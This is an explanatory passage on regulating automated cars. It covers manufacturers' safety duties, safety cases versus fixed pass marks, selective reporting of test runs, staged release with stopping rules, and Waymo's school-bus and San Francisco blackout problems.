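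Both documents require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer has four main duties, each of which could have helped with one of the failures described earlier.

| Duty | What the manufacturer does | How it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Controls risks from development to daily use, subject to audit | An auditor asks how many remote requests staff can answer in a blackout |
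| Safety case | Presents claims, arguments and evidence that the car is safe enough | A reviewer sees that stopping for a bus depends on a remote agent's answer |
| Simulated, track and road tests | Shows that the car drives safely and that the simulations are credible | Engineers rerun school-bus cases after changing the predictions |
| In-service monitoring | Tracks performance and reports significant safety events | The authority learns of violations after a repair |

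A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can check. For school buses, the broad claim might be that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off. This holds only if the sensors detect the signals, no other feature moves the car, and remote staff answer correctly. The manufacturer has to support each smaller claim with evidence, such as replays of recorded buses, simulations with heavy traffic, and results from seeded errors. A good safety case also lists the doubts that remain, such as types of bus missing from the recordings.

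Under the draft rules, the authorities would judge whether the test environments were suitable and could demand audits, demonstrations or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a June 2026 proposal would also make manufacturers document what each simulation tool covers and its limits.

### Fixed pass marks or a safety case

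According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports requirements based on performance rather than detailed prescriptions.

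There are good reasons to prefer a safety case to a fixed list of tests. No list can cover every street, and one written for slow city taxis would not suit motorway lorries. Manufacturers can also tune a system to tests they know in advance, as Volkswagen did with laboratory emissions tests. A fixed list also goes out of date quickly, while an authority can ask for new evidence in a safety case as soon as a new kind of failure appears.

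A safety case can mislead a reviewer even if every number in it is accurate, because the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Suppose a car fails, on average, once in 1,000 simulated runs. A set of 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of containing no failures. If the manufacturer runs five such sets and submits only the best, it has about a 90% chance of presenting a set with no failures.

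A manufacturer can also wrongly convince itself that its system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the dangers but was of very poor quality. The people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

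Supporters of safety cases can reply that fixed tests are also open to selection, since a company can keep trying until it passes. The most useful safeguard would be to make manufacturers register their main tests beforehand and report every result. Authorities also need enough skilled staff to run some tests of their own, using cases the manufacturer has not seen. A small set of compulsory tests, such as stopping for a school bus in traffic, could supplement the safety case. A manufacturer would find it hard to explain away a failure on any of these, although passing them all would not prove that the car was safe.

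The rules will probably change as evidence from the road comes in. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls them a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and says the true test will be operational experience. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal of October 2026 for an emergency recovery plan covering failures across a whole fleet. This would address the San Francisco problem directly, but it is only a candidate for the next version of the rules.

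### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company starts with a few units in easy conditions and expands only if they perform well. As it would before a red-team exercise, the company should decide beforehand what result would make it pause, who can order the pause, and how it will take the system out of service.

Suppose a company runs 100 cars for a month, considers an average of four minor collisions acceptable, and pauses the release if there are nine or more. If collisions happen independently, this rule has the following chances of stopping the release.

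| True average for the month | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|
| 4 collisions, as expected | 2% |
| 8 collisions | 41% |
| 12 collisions | 84% |

The rule seldom stops a good system and usually catches a very bad one, but it is more likely than not to miss a doubling of the collision rate. A lower threshold would catch more problems and cause more unnecessary pauses. A month of data from 100 cars is too little to show much about the risk of deaths, whatever rule is used. The company should therefore add measures that give an earlier warning, such as near misses, traffic violations and waiting times for remote help.

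An early stage may also be too small to include the situation that causes a failure. Waymo's faulty August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known school-bus case came after that. The cars that had the release earlier may have met too few stopped buses. In San Francisco, the problem depended on the number of cars, so a stage with a small fleet would not have revealed it. Each large expansion therefore needs its own test of shared resources.

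Stopping a service can take longer than a company expects. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because many cars were still on the streets. A stopping rule based on waiting times could have triggered the suspension earlier, while most of the cars could still reach a parking space or depot.

The main objection to staged release is that it makes the public part of the test. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but pedestrians, other drivers and patients waiting for an ambulance don't choose to be affected by it. In 2023 SFMTA objected that the state was about to approve Waymo's driverless service without conditions that would address the city's concerns. After the power cut, Local News Matters wrote that San Franciscans had in effect supplied Waymo with valuable research and development.

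Some faults appear only when many driverless cars share real streets with real people, so any release exposes the public to some of these faults. But if Waymo's cars do cause about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a long delay in releasing them would leave more people injured. Still, the first people exposed took the risk before anyone had this evidence.

Regulators can make the arrangement fairer by limiting the early stages and requiring companies to pay for the emergency services' extra work. They can also publish the results. San Francisco still cannot see where Waymo's 1,593 stops happened or how long each lasted, because the company treats the detailed data as confidential.

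The people affected could also have some say in when a release stops. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the school-bus problem. Waymo disagreed, and the district could only keep counting violations. A permit could settle such disputes in advance by specifying how many confirmed violations would require the cars to stay away from school routes during those hours.
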